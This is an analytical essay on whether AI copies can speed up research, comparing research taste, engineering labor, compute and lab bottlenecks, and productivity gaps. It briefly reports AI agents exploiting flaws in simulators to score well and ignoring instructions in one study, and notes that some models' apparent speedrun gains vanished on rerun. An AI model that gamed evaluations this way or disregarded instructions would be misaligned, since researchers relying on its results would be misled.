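Research taste is judgment about which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, adds that people have to exercise it before they know the outcome. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, contrasts two accounts of where it comes from. Richard Hamming, a researcher at Bell Labs, thought great research depended more on courage and a sense of beauty than on raw intelligence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks people learn taste from examples, and that some people need fewer examples than others. He describes taste as partly an intuition that an odd result matters and partly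 explicit knowledge that lets a researcher explain why.

Taste is mostly not routine, because people with the same training often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. At first, the answers matched other researchers' opinions 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers talked through their disagreements and Baig and colleagues kept only the most confident judgments.

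An input is scarce if a little more of it would add more than a little more of any other input. Employers' pay for it is one sign of its scarcity. A better test is to hold the engineering fixed and change who makes the research choices, or to make engineering labor abundant and see where projects go wrong. Researchers ran both kinds of experiment in 2026.

### Engineers or ideas

The disagreement is clearest when people discuss AI companies. Some think that AI systems about as good as a typical engineer at such a company could make its researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster, just by doing dull engineering very quickly and cheaply. They argue that engineering is most of the labor in AI research, that plenty of people have reasonable research taste, and that companies want fast, skilled engineers about as much as they want research scientists.

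Others think that progress comes mainly from picking the right idea and applying it to a large model. Ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, so ten times as many small experiments might reveal little about which idea deserves a large training run. Ideas that work separately can also interfere with one another. For example, one might need data in a form that another has rearranged to save time, and only somebody who knows the whole system can decide what to do. These skeptics also argue that if ordinary engineering were holding AI companies back, the companies would have used their enormous budgets to hire engineers until it no longer did. The skeptics guess that AI without good judgment might double the pace of the human part of the work, but not raise it tenfold.

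The optimists answer that companies have never been able to hire workers like these. At early 2025 prices, fifty copies that each wrote about 50 words a second, and spent three-quarters of their time waiting for experiments, would have cost about $8,000 each per year, or $400,000 in total, roughly the pay of one good engineer. The copies would work around the clock and much faster than a person, and a company could add or remove them at will. More labor could even ease a shortage of computing power, because the copies could rewrite experiments to use less of it.

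The hiring argument is weaker than it appears. A company stops hiring when the next engineer is worth only what she costs, so its decision to stop at $400,000 per engineer doesn't show how many more it would use at $8,000 each. It also doesn't show what engineers who think ten times as fast would be worth, since no company can hire them today. The skeptics' stronger argument is that a few senior people choose which ideas get a large training run. Faster engineers bring them results sooner and better-tested ideas, but the senior people still have to think and confer at human speed.

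### Cheap execution with fixed judgment

The economist Johan Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory whose leader has a fixed amount of judgment, C, and buys execution, X, which includes running experiments, writing code and collecting data. The laboratory's output is

C^(1−β) × X^β

Fourie uses a β of 0.6 as a benchmark. If execution becomes ten times cheaper and the laboratory's budget stays the same, it can buy ten times as much, and output rises 4-fold. If funders let the laboratory grow as long as the added output is worth more than it costs, it buys about 300 times as much execution, and output rises about 30-fold. So cheap labor could raise output a great deal even if judgment stayed fixed.

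These gains depend on the assumption in Fourie's formula that the elasticity of substitution between judgment and execution is one. If it were 0.5, with the same weights, ten times as much execution would raise output only 2.2-fold, and no amount of execution could raise it more than 2.5-fold. As in the economists' models of weak links, the answer depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured well for judgment and execution.

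Fourie mainly wants to predict the size of research teams. Cheaper execution makes more research worthwhile, but AI also takes over some of the team members' work. In his model, teams may therefore grow and then shrink, with at most one peak. In a field where AI can do all the execution, the team ends up as a single leader directing machines. Algebra and theoretical computer science come closest to this case. He forecasts that teams in such fields will peak around 2027 if researchers adopt AI immediately, and around 2028 if they take a realistic amount of time.

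His data on 2,279 lead researchers and their preprints show no detectable effect on team size through 2025. This is not evidence for or against the model, because social scientists, at least, only began using coding agents in large numbers in late December 2025. His forecast would also fail if researchers never handed over nearly all the execution that AI could do.

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into choosing questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing them. He thinks AI is best at generating designs, where there are too many possibilities to try but the goal is clear and there is plenty of data. In drug discovery, that has moved the bottleneck to clinical trials. In chip design, people still have to decide what the chip is for and choose its basic architecture.

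Oettl calculates research productivity by multiplying the four stages together and concludes that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the rest. But multiplying the stages creates no such bottleneck, because designs that were ten times better would make research ten times as productive. If the elasticity of substitution between stages were 0.5, with equal weights on all four, even infinitely good design would raise productivity by only a third.

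### Whether many tries can replace a good choice

If labor is nearly free, a laboratory may not need to choose its ideas well, because it could try a thousand and keep the best. How much this helps depends mainly on how often an exceptionally good idea turns up.

Suppose the average idea is worth 2 units. In one field, values follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of ideas are worth between 1 and 3. In another field, the distribution has a heavy tail. No idea is worth less than 1, and the share of ideas worth more than v is 1/v², so one idea in a hundred is worth more than 10 and one in ten thousand is worth more than 100. The table shows the average value of the best idea if somebody can recognize it.

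| Ideas tried | Best idea, normal distribution | Best idea, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 1,770 |

Going from a thousand tries to a million raises the value of the best idea by about a third with the normal distribution and more than thirtyfold with the heavy-tailed one.

More tries can also make up for worse taste more easily when the tail is heavy. Suppose a researcher with better taste draws from a better set of ideas. If idea quality is normally distributed, about 4 ordinary tries match one try by a researcher whose ideas are one standard deviation better. Matching a three standard deviation advantage takes about 450 tries, and matching five takes about two million. With the heavy tail, a team whose ideas are ten times worse can keep up by trying roughly a hundred times as many. That would be infeasible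 for human teams, but AI copies might manage it.

Samuel Kortum based a theory of economic growth on this kind of search in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). In his model, researchers draw new techniques at random, and a technique is useful only if it beats the best one so far. After n draws, the next one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best yet, whatever the distribution. A thousand draws produce about seven and a half records on average, and the next thousand produce fewer than one. If the distribution has a heavy tail, each record improves on the last by about the same percentage, so steady growth requires an exponentially growing number of draws.

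*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The chip industry kept up the doubling by adding researchers, so more effort can make up for harder ideas, although people often cite the finding as bad news for growth. The finding doesn't show how much of the added effort was routine.

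### Recognizing the good ideas

The table assumes that somebody can identify the best idea. If the ideas' values are normally distributed, a test whose scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true values halves the gain from trying many ideas. The best choice from a thousand ideas checked this way is worth about 3.6, hardly more than the best of ten checked perfectly. If the test is no better than chance, a thousand tries are worth no more than one. Checking must also be quick. An expert who needs half a day per idea would take about two years to check a thousand.

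According to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that a swarm of agents can work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that his agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut the training time needed to reach a fixed standard by about 11%. Karpathy didn't consider this groundbreaking research, but he had not found the improvements himself. His test took five minutes, and most fields have no test that quick.

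Extra tries also help less if they resemble one another. Kanke gave six AI models recent papers on language processing and asked each model to propose five small follow-up experiments. On one paper, the four larger models all listed the same experiment first, both when working alone and as teams. A thousand copies with the same habits may therefore amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tries. People who use AI may also be converging on similar work. Oettl cites a study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences in which scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as others but studied a 4.6% narrower range of topics. The most productive scientists may have adopted AI first, so AI may not have caused the whole difference in output.

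### Fruit that the agents cannot reach

Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach. People and robots find apples at rates r_H and r_A, and x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on each. The share of apples still on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

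People and robots can both pick the low apples, but only people can pick the high ones. Unlimited robots would pick all the low apples immediately. Suppose people alone would pick half of the remaining apples every year. If robots can reach half of the apples, even an unlimited number of them would save people only one year of work. If they can reach 90%, they would save 3.3 years. In either case the saving happens once, and people then go on picking half of the remaining apples each year.

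This explains how one agent can match one person on a short project while two agents do not match two people. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that, as of March 2026, agents could improve leading algorithms by about as much as an expert could in a week, and that a second run would not add another week's worth of progress. The estimate is loose, and elsewhere in the same article they put it at about a month. Their model also leaves out that a human discovery can put new improvements within the agents' reach. Each new generation of AI that can find harder improvements would bring another one-time gain.

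METR (2026) later tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to under 2. By METR's estimate, each further 1% reduction now takes a skilled person about 16 hours, worth about $2,500. METR then let six AI models work on the problem, with up to $10,000 for each run, and calculated what the same progress would have cost with people doing the work. For the best model, it was about $3,300, or about three days of a person's work. For two older models it was zero, because their apparent improvements disappeared when METR reran the tests.

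The budget figure depends heavily on how much human progress costs. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the best model's figure falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the figure rises to $14,400. The kind of work the agents did is more informative. One agent produced about 650 variants, mostly by adjusting the same few settings, and gained about 1%. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he liked a few, including a faster way of loading data.

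Two of the leading human contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One needed about 20 hours of tinkering to find the signal for a single record, but once an idea clicked, carrying it out was usually fast. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. This partly supports the case for routine labor, because a fast copy could test the ideas that fail, but somebody has to supply ideas different enough to be worth testing.

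The contest is also an unusually hard place for agents to help. People had already spent an estimated 1,650 hours on it, and since early 2025 no single contribution had cut the time by more than 8%, so the gains did not come mainly from a few large improvements. A hospital's scheduling software, which perhaps nobody has ever tried to improve, may have far more easy improvements left.

### Nearly free engineering and an open question

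Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when engineering labor is abundant but the agent has no score to improve. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data faces a new kind of data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a publishable paper on each question, with $3,000 to run the model and a separate budget for experiments. A researcher from each original paper's team then graded the agent's work.

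The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction about this expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so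 more labor of the same kind would probably not have helped.

Some of the failures had little to do with taste. The agents exceeded the page limit, ignored instructions and lost track of time. Any trained researcher knows that a test on too little data can't rule out an idea, so avoiding that mistake is routine in the sense used here. More reliable agents might therefore do much better without becoming more inventive. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or just got stuck on their first approach.

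Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had answered the same questions in their own way. Several of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. However, they released most of the records for others to check, and they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model spent its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, and had little money left to test the best one properly.

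### Measurements of AI judgment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight AI research problems, each with a numerical score to improve. To keep the engineering the same for everyone, they gave people and AI models the same AI programmer to carry out their experiments. The participants only chose experiments and interpreted the results. Each had up to 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

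The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing time than the expert to reach the same result, or about 17 hours instead of 40. The uncertainty around the 2.3 figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The average cost was about a thirtieth that of a human attempt. The leading models' efficiency by this measure of computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

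If people have already chosen the problem and can check progress quickly, judgment about which experiment to run next may no longer be scarce. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick, clear feedback, and they warn that this may overstate progress. But the models also spent less money than the experts, and might do better with an equal budget.

Kanke's study is less favorable, even though it includes Opus 5.5. The models had to choose questions as well as experiments. Other AI systems then carried out all 415 proposals, including those the models ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that these choices were better than the first experiment each model wrote down. Teams of copies cost about 50% more than single agents and produced no clear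 overall improvement.

But Kanke also found a lot of useful work. The AI judges, which may be too generous to AI work, considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. The other 121 were mostly obvious next steps or checks of the paper's claims that nobody had yet published. Routine labor could supply new results like these in large numbers.

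Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and checked how well these matched papers published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature and 18% at stating the same ideas. They proposed the same tasks and methods as people but rarely the same specific plans. These figures measure how much the models resemble human researchers, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else had thought of would score badly.

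The TASTE test of research proposals has a similar limitation, because it scores models on agreement with researchers' choices, which is easier to measure than good judgment. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. Leading models did badly on *TastyBench*, which tests whether they can predict which papers will gather citations fastest, but its creators suspect that citations are a flawed stand-in for quality.

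Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history* describes how Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments from real work sessions at which one of its researchers had gone off course. The company showed the models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. In 64% of these cases, Claude Mythos Preview gave a better answer than the researcher had. On 127 other decisions, where the researcher had chosen well, it improved on the choice only about 20% of the time. An AI system like this could save a great deal of wasted work by catching mistakes, even if it seldom improved on good decisions.

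Such records could also help developers train models to judge research ideas better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas that researchers had already tested on the same benchmark and used them to train small models to predict which idea would score higher. If this works well, judgment in fields with shared benchmarks could become as easy to copy as engineering. But the method needs many past results with clear scores, and the newest research questions have the fewest of these.

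AI companies do not yet appear to rely on AI for their biggest decisions. Kanke cites a 2026 METR assessment of agents inside four leading companies, which found no evidence that any of the companies depended on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

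## Whether experiments and computing power hold research back

Choosing a good experiment helps little until somebody runs it. Scientists who work with cells, chemicals or patients often think that testing ideas, rather than having or judging them, will limit what AI can add to their fields. AI researchers have a similar worry about computing power, because they don't have enough of it to test all the ideas they would like to.

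### What scientists say slows them down

Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, tried to measure how AI is changing research. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group ran the study, and 15 of its 18 authors list Google or DeepMind as an employer. They used about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized models such as AlphaFold, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

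Nearly half of the surveyed researchers used AI every day. On average they said it saved them just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. If they work 40 hours a week, they now do in 33 hours what used to take 40, which is about 1.2 times as fast. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking what the AI produced, and 46% more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps a little over five.

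About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) adds that nearly a quarter named experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. So most apparently had a different main constraint.

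The survey is probably a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. Codreanu and colleagues recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and the respondents estimated their own savings. Google also sells the kind of system it was studying, so it has more reason to exaggerate the savings than the backlog, although Google DeepMind is investing in automated laboratories and wants governments to pay for more of them.

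A longer backlog slows science only if it contains ideas worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble that his team had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many deserve a test. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

Some of the ideas may also be too expensive to test. *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (Infobae, 2026) describes a case that *Nature* had reported. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Google's hypothesis-generating system, Co-Scientist, how to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting its misreading of the question. Overnight, the system went through more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which her group had never considered. Weeks later she repeated the request,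 asking for a strategy that fit the time limit and budget of a doctorate, and the system returned no viable hypothesis.

### The part of the job AI does least

Scientists use AI less for collecting data than for most other work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. The table compares the tasks in those sessions with how researchers spend their time, using figures from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026).

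| Task | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude research sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Analyzing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communicating | 16% | 32% |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

By Amdahl's law, research would go about 1.8 times faster if AI analyzed data and wrote papers instantly but did nothing else, and 3.5 times faster if it instantly did everything except collect data. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between research tasks, the second figure rises to about 12, provided that researchers could spend all the time they saved on collecting data. That would require enough instruments, patients or field sites.

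These are averages over all fields, and data collection probably includes some desk work, such as copying figures out of old records. A historian and a cell biologist may both spend a quarter of their time on it, but AI copies could take over far more of the historian's data collection.

Checking also takes up scientists' time. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. Two of the authors work for OpenAI and the third is a paid contractor there.

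### What automated laboratories can run

If experiments hold research back, laboratories could automate them too. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays, and a software agent uses each result to choose the next test. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the A-Lab completes this cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But the robots can't always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills. When they can't, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely, using the laboratory's cameras.

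At the A-Lab, running experiments faster did not make the conclusions reliable. In 2023 the lab's team reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper.

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can run only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. For now, robots that move sample cups are little help to a laboratory that needs people to look after mice. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

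Automation works fairly well for antibodies, but AI can still design them much faster than automated labs can test them. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* describes two cases reported by companies. BigHat Biosciences used Claude and automated equipment to make and test about 1,010 antibody variants in ten weeks. Divergence Labs used Claude to generate about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. At BigHat's pace, testing all of those designs would take nearly seven years. Not every design needs testing, though, and Divergence's first experiments already found 23 that did part of what the treatment requires.

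More laboratory capacity can shorten projects whose experiments seem to have to run one after another, though the number of tests needed rises. Suppose a biologist wants the lowest of 1,000 doses that kills a cell, and each test takes two weeks because the cells need time to grow. If she runs one test at a time and halves the range each time, she needs ten rounds, or 20 weeks. If she runs nine tests at once, each round cuts the range to a tenth, so she finishes in three rounds, or six weeks, using 27 tests. If she runs 999 tests at once, she finishes in two weeks. That is ten times faster than running one test at a time, but it takes about a hundred times as many tests, and adding more tests can't shorten the project any further.

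### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and a computer can check any proof written in a formal language such as Lean. An AI system can therefore attempt a proof thousands of times without waiting for anyone to check its work.

AI has moved much faster in mathematics than in laboratory science, probably in large part because mathematical results are easier to check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a February 2026 contest in which mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. The company's Aletheia system, which pairs a program that writes proofs with one that looks for flaws in them, solved six within the week allowed. In the autumn OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven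 Biomedical Discovery* (Ada Fang, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems that had been open for decades, in areas where checking takes almost no time or money, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Human review may still slow mathematics. Thang Luong, who leads the Aletheia project, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces proofs faster than people can review them. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is correct, but people have to understand it to build on its ideas, and they have to decide whether the theorem matters.

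Other sciences have parts that resemble mathematics. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* describes how the physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to produce 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months by looking for problems that needed mostly calculation or existing data. He found the results were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts helped steer them.

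In medicine, testing takes the longest, and clinical testing of a promising molecule can take a decade. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, even though computational design and screening have improved greatly. They cite an estimate of $2.6 billion per drug.

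Part of that cost pays for work that AI copies could do. Tomašev and colleagues list patient recruitment, administrative staff and monitoring among the reasons that trials have become more expensive. Abundant routine labor could therefore make trials cheaper and somewhat shorter. Suppose a trial takes a year to plan, a year to recruit patients, three years to follow them and a year to analyze and review. If planning, analysis and review took no time, the trial would still take four years, down from six.

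Volunteers for clinical trials are also limited. If AI helped produce treatments for narrower groups of patients, each trial would have to recruit from a smaller pool, and some would take longer.

### Five researchers and a 900-fold increase

AI research looks more like mathematics than medicine because its experiments run on computers, but those experiments can be very large. In March 2024 Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about its scenario of thirty copies per employee, each thinking thirty times as fast. The researchers first considered a project of their own that had lasted at least a month, and then AI progress as a whole, which they thought might be 2 to 20 times faster. They stressed how uncertain they were.

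Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said their field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so abundant labor would not speed it up enormously. Another thought AI was probably due for a change of basic approach within three to ten years, like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Abundant labor would greatly speed up the exploratory work that leads to such a change.

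Two assumptions in the scenario favor the AI copies. Each copy is as skilled as the employee it replaces, so it can choose experiments as well as write code, which is more than routine labor. The companies also have enough chips to run all the copies without taking any from experiments, though in practice the two uses would compete. On the other hand, Forethought assumed that computing power would keep growing at its recent rate, and some interviewees thought the copies would help companies get more of it.

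Five people are a very small sample, and Forethought found them through its own professional contacts. It thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The five also had to imagine the copies, since no AI system in early 2024 could do much research by itself.

The range from 2 to 20 leaves the main question open. By Amdahl's law, labor limits half of the work if the low estimate is right and 95% if the high one is. With an elasticity of one, the same estimates would give thinking a weight of 0.10 to 0.44 in AI progress. An interviewee who says "ten times" could believe that experiments matter little, or that they matter a lot but clever researchers can get more out of them.

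### Whether labor can replace computing power

Epoch AI doubts that thinking can replace experiments, while optimists expect AI copies to find ways to use fewer chips. This is hard to settle from the history of AI companies, because their staff and computing power grew together. Nobody has seen a leading company increase its labor a hundredfold without adding chips.

How much computing power limits research depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Suppose that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and the chips available for research grow twofold. If researchers can learn what they need from tests of a fixed size, the number they can run doubles each year, and chips will seldom hold them back. If a test is informative only when it is at least a hundredth the size of the largest run, the number they can run halves each year, falling to about 3% of today's number after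 five years. Abundant labor would help research a great deal in the first case and much less in the second.

Forethought's interviewees gave evidence on both sides. Small experiments are already standard practice, and they are limited mostly by the time people take to write the code, so AI copies that did only routine programming could run far more of them. But one interviewee said that some methods work only at large scale. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers worked on OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested the idea only on small models might have abandoned it.

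In the NanoGPT speedrun, which favors small tests, ideas seemed scarcer than computing power. But this is weak evidence about AI companies, whose models are vastly larger.

### Ways around the limit

Researchers who can't run more experiments can try to learn more from each one. How much they can gain depends on the share of their experiments that now teach them nothing useful. If one experiment in five is useful, choosing experiments perfectly would make them five times as productive, but if half are, it would only double their output.

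There is some direct evidence that AI can do research with less computing time, since the best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests needed less than half as much as a human expert. But that saving comes from choosing experiments well, which is not routine. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that people are already good at selecting experiments, and that noise in the data limits how much better anyone could become. Another thought that some experiments are far more valuable than others, so choosing more of the best ones could help a lot.

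In laboratory science the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, and two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The result is encouraging, but it covers only five drugs in one laboratory, and Google DeepMind chose the example to describe its own system.

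Fewer mistakes in experiments would also save computing time, and finding mistakes is largely routine. If bugs spoiled a quarter of all computing time, removing them would let the same chips do a third more useful work. Nobody has measured how much time bugs spoil, so the only evidence is opinion. Forethought's interviewees said that large experiments lose little to coding errors because researchers try them at small scale first. One expected a significant gain if "bugs" included experiments that asked a misguided question. AI copies could also watch every run and stop the hopeless ones early.

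Simulation and prediction have the best record of reducing the need for experiments, but only for some questions. According to Google DeepMind (2024), finding the shape of one protein by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, while AlphaFold's predictions for 200 million proteins are free. Measuring all of them at $100,000 each would cost $20 trillion, which nobody would have paid, so the predictions are worth far less than that. They still save many experiments. However, people had to invent AlphaFold and spend decades measuring the protein shapes it learned from.

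Tomašev and colleagues think scientists should use simulations to filter ideas before testing them, not to replace the tests. Simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well only because of a flaw in the simulator. Old data, such as hospital records, can show that patients who took a drug did better, but usually not whether the drug was the reason.

The last way is to use cheap labor to build more laboratories and buy more chips. One of Forethought's interviewees thought the best use of abundant thinking might be to develop physical laboratories that return results much faster, since fields such as robotics and protein design are short of real-world data. Another expected companies to have some copies do paid work and to spend the income on computing power.

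Nobody has yet shown this at scale. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of automated laboratories, far less than the estimated $2.6 billion cost of one new drug. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, forecasts that humanoid robots will handle mice and slice tissue, and that every laboratory will be able to run day and night. Existing laboratories could then do more, because an instrument that runs around the clock does about four times as much as one that runs 40 hours a week. But this depends on robots that can do the physical work, which AI copies at a desk cannot do. The copies could now do the paperwork, such as designing the laboratory, ordering its equipment, writing its protocols and preparing its permits. How much sooner a laboratory would open depends on how much of the preparation time goes to this work rather than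 to waiting for builders, suppliers and inspectors.

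## What spreading existing best practice can add

Best practice is the most effective method already in use somewhere for a given task, and most firms, hospitals and countries fall well short of it. Copying such a method takes no new laboratory and little research taste, because someone has already tested it. If AI copies could close the gaps in practice, output might rise a great deal without any discovery. The increase would depend on how large the gaps are and whether more knowledge or labor would close them.

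### How far most producers fall short

Factories that make the same kind of product differ widely in how much they produce from the same inputs. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average narrow American industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile with the same measured labor, capital and materials. "Narrow" means something like saw-blade manufacturing, the example in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012). If the 90th-percentile plant leads the median plant by the same ratio as the median leads the 10th, a median plant that caught up with the 90th percentile would make 39% more from the same inputs.

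Better methods explain only part of the productivity differences between plants. Measured productivity also reflects better workers, high prices charged by firms with little competition, and errors in the data. Syverson considers the differences persistent because a plant keeps roughly 60–80% of its lead from one year to the next. But at that rate only 8–33% of a lead would remain after five years, which means many of the plants ahead today are not permanently better run.

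*What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 American plants and found that differences in management account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, about as much as research spending and twice as much as information technology. If the typical plant closed only that fifth of its gap, it would make about 7% more, compared with 39% more if it closed the whole gap. The survey also found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. Those firms already used the better method in one plant but had not carried it to the others, so ignorance can't be the only obstacle.

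The gaps are wider in poorer countries. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, measured the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles at about 5 in both countries, compared with 3.3 in the United States on the same measure. They estimated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India if each country divided its capital and labor among plants as well as the United States does.

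Hsieh and Klenow's figures measure the gain from moving machines and workers to the plants that would use them best. Every plant keeps its own methods, so the figures include no gain from spreading know-how. State-owned Chinese plants, for example, earned 41% less from the same inputs than private ones, a pattern consistent with subsidies keeping them open. AI copies that knew every manufacturing technique could not move a loan from a politically connected factory to a better one.

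Know-how could still explain some of the productivity gap between countries that misallocation does not. Hsieh and Klenow roughly estimated that American manufacturing in 1997 was 2.3 times as productive as China's in 1998 and 2.6 times as productive as India's in 1994. They attributed about half of the Chinese gap and a third of the Indian one to misallocation, which leaves American manufacturing about 1.5 times as productive as China's and 1.9 times as productive as India's. The remaining gaps reflect every other difference between the countries, including infrastructure, and the estimates are sensitive to data errors.

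### Teaching Indian textile firms to keep records

The best evidence that known methods can raise productivity comes from a randomized trial at large textile firms in India. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013) gave some plants free consulting and the control plants only a brief diagnosis. The consultants recommended 38 practices that had been standard in rich countries for decades, such as recording defects every day, servicing looms before they broke down and cataloguing the yarn in the storeroom.

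The practices worked by revealing problems sooner. A faulty loom might previously have spoiled cloth for several weeks, because the workers who mended the cloth had no way to report the cause. Once the plant recorded defects daily, managers could deal with the loom at the next day's quality meeting. Some firms had also been buying yarn without knowing they already owned large stocks of it.

Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants. The trial included only 17 firms, though. The owners would not show anyone their internal accounts, partly because they under-reported profits to avoid tax, so Bloom and colleagues had to calculate the gain from changes in quality, stocks and output.

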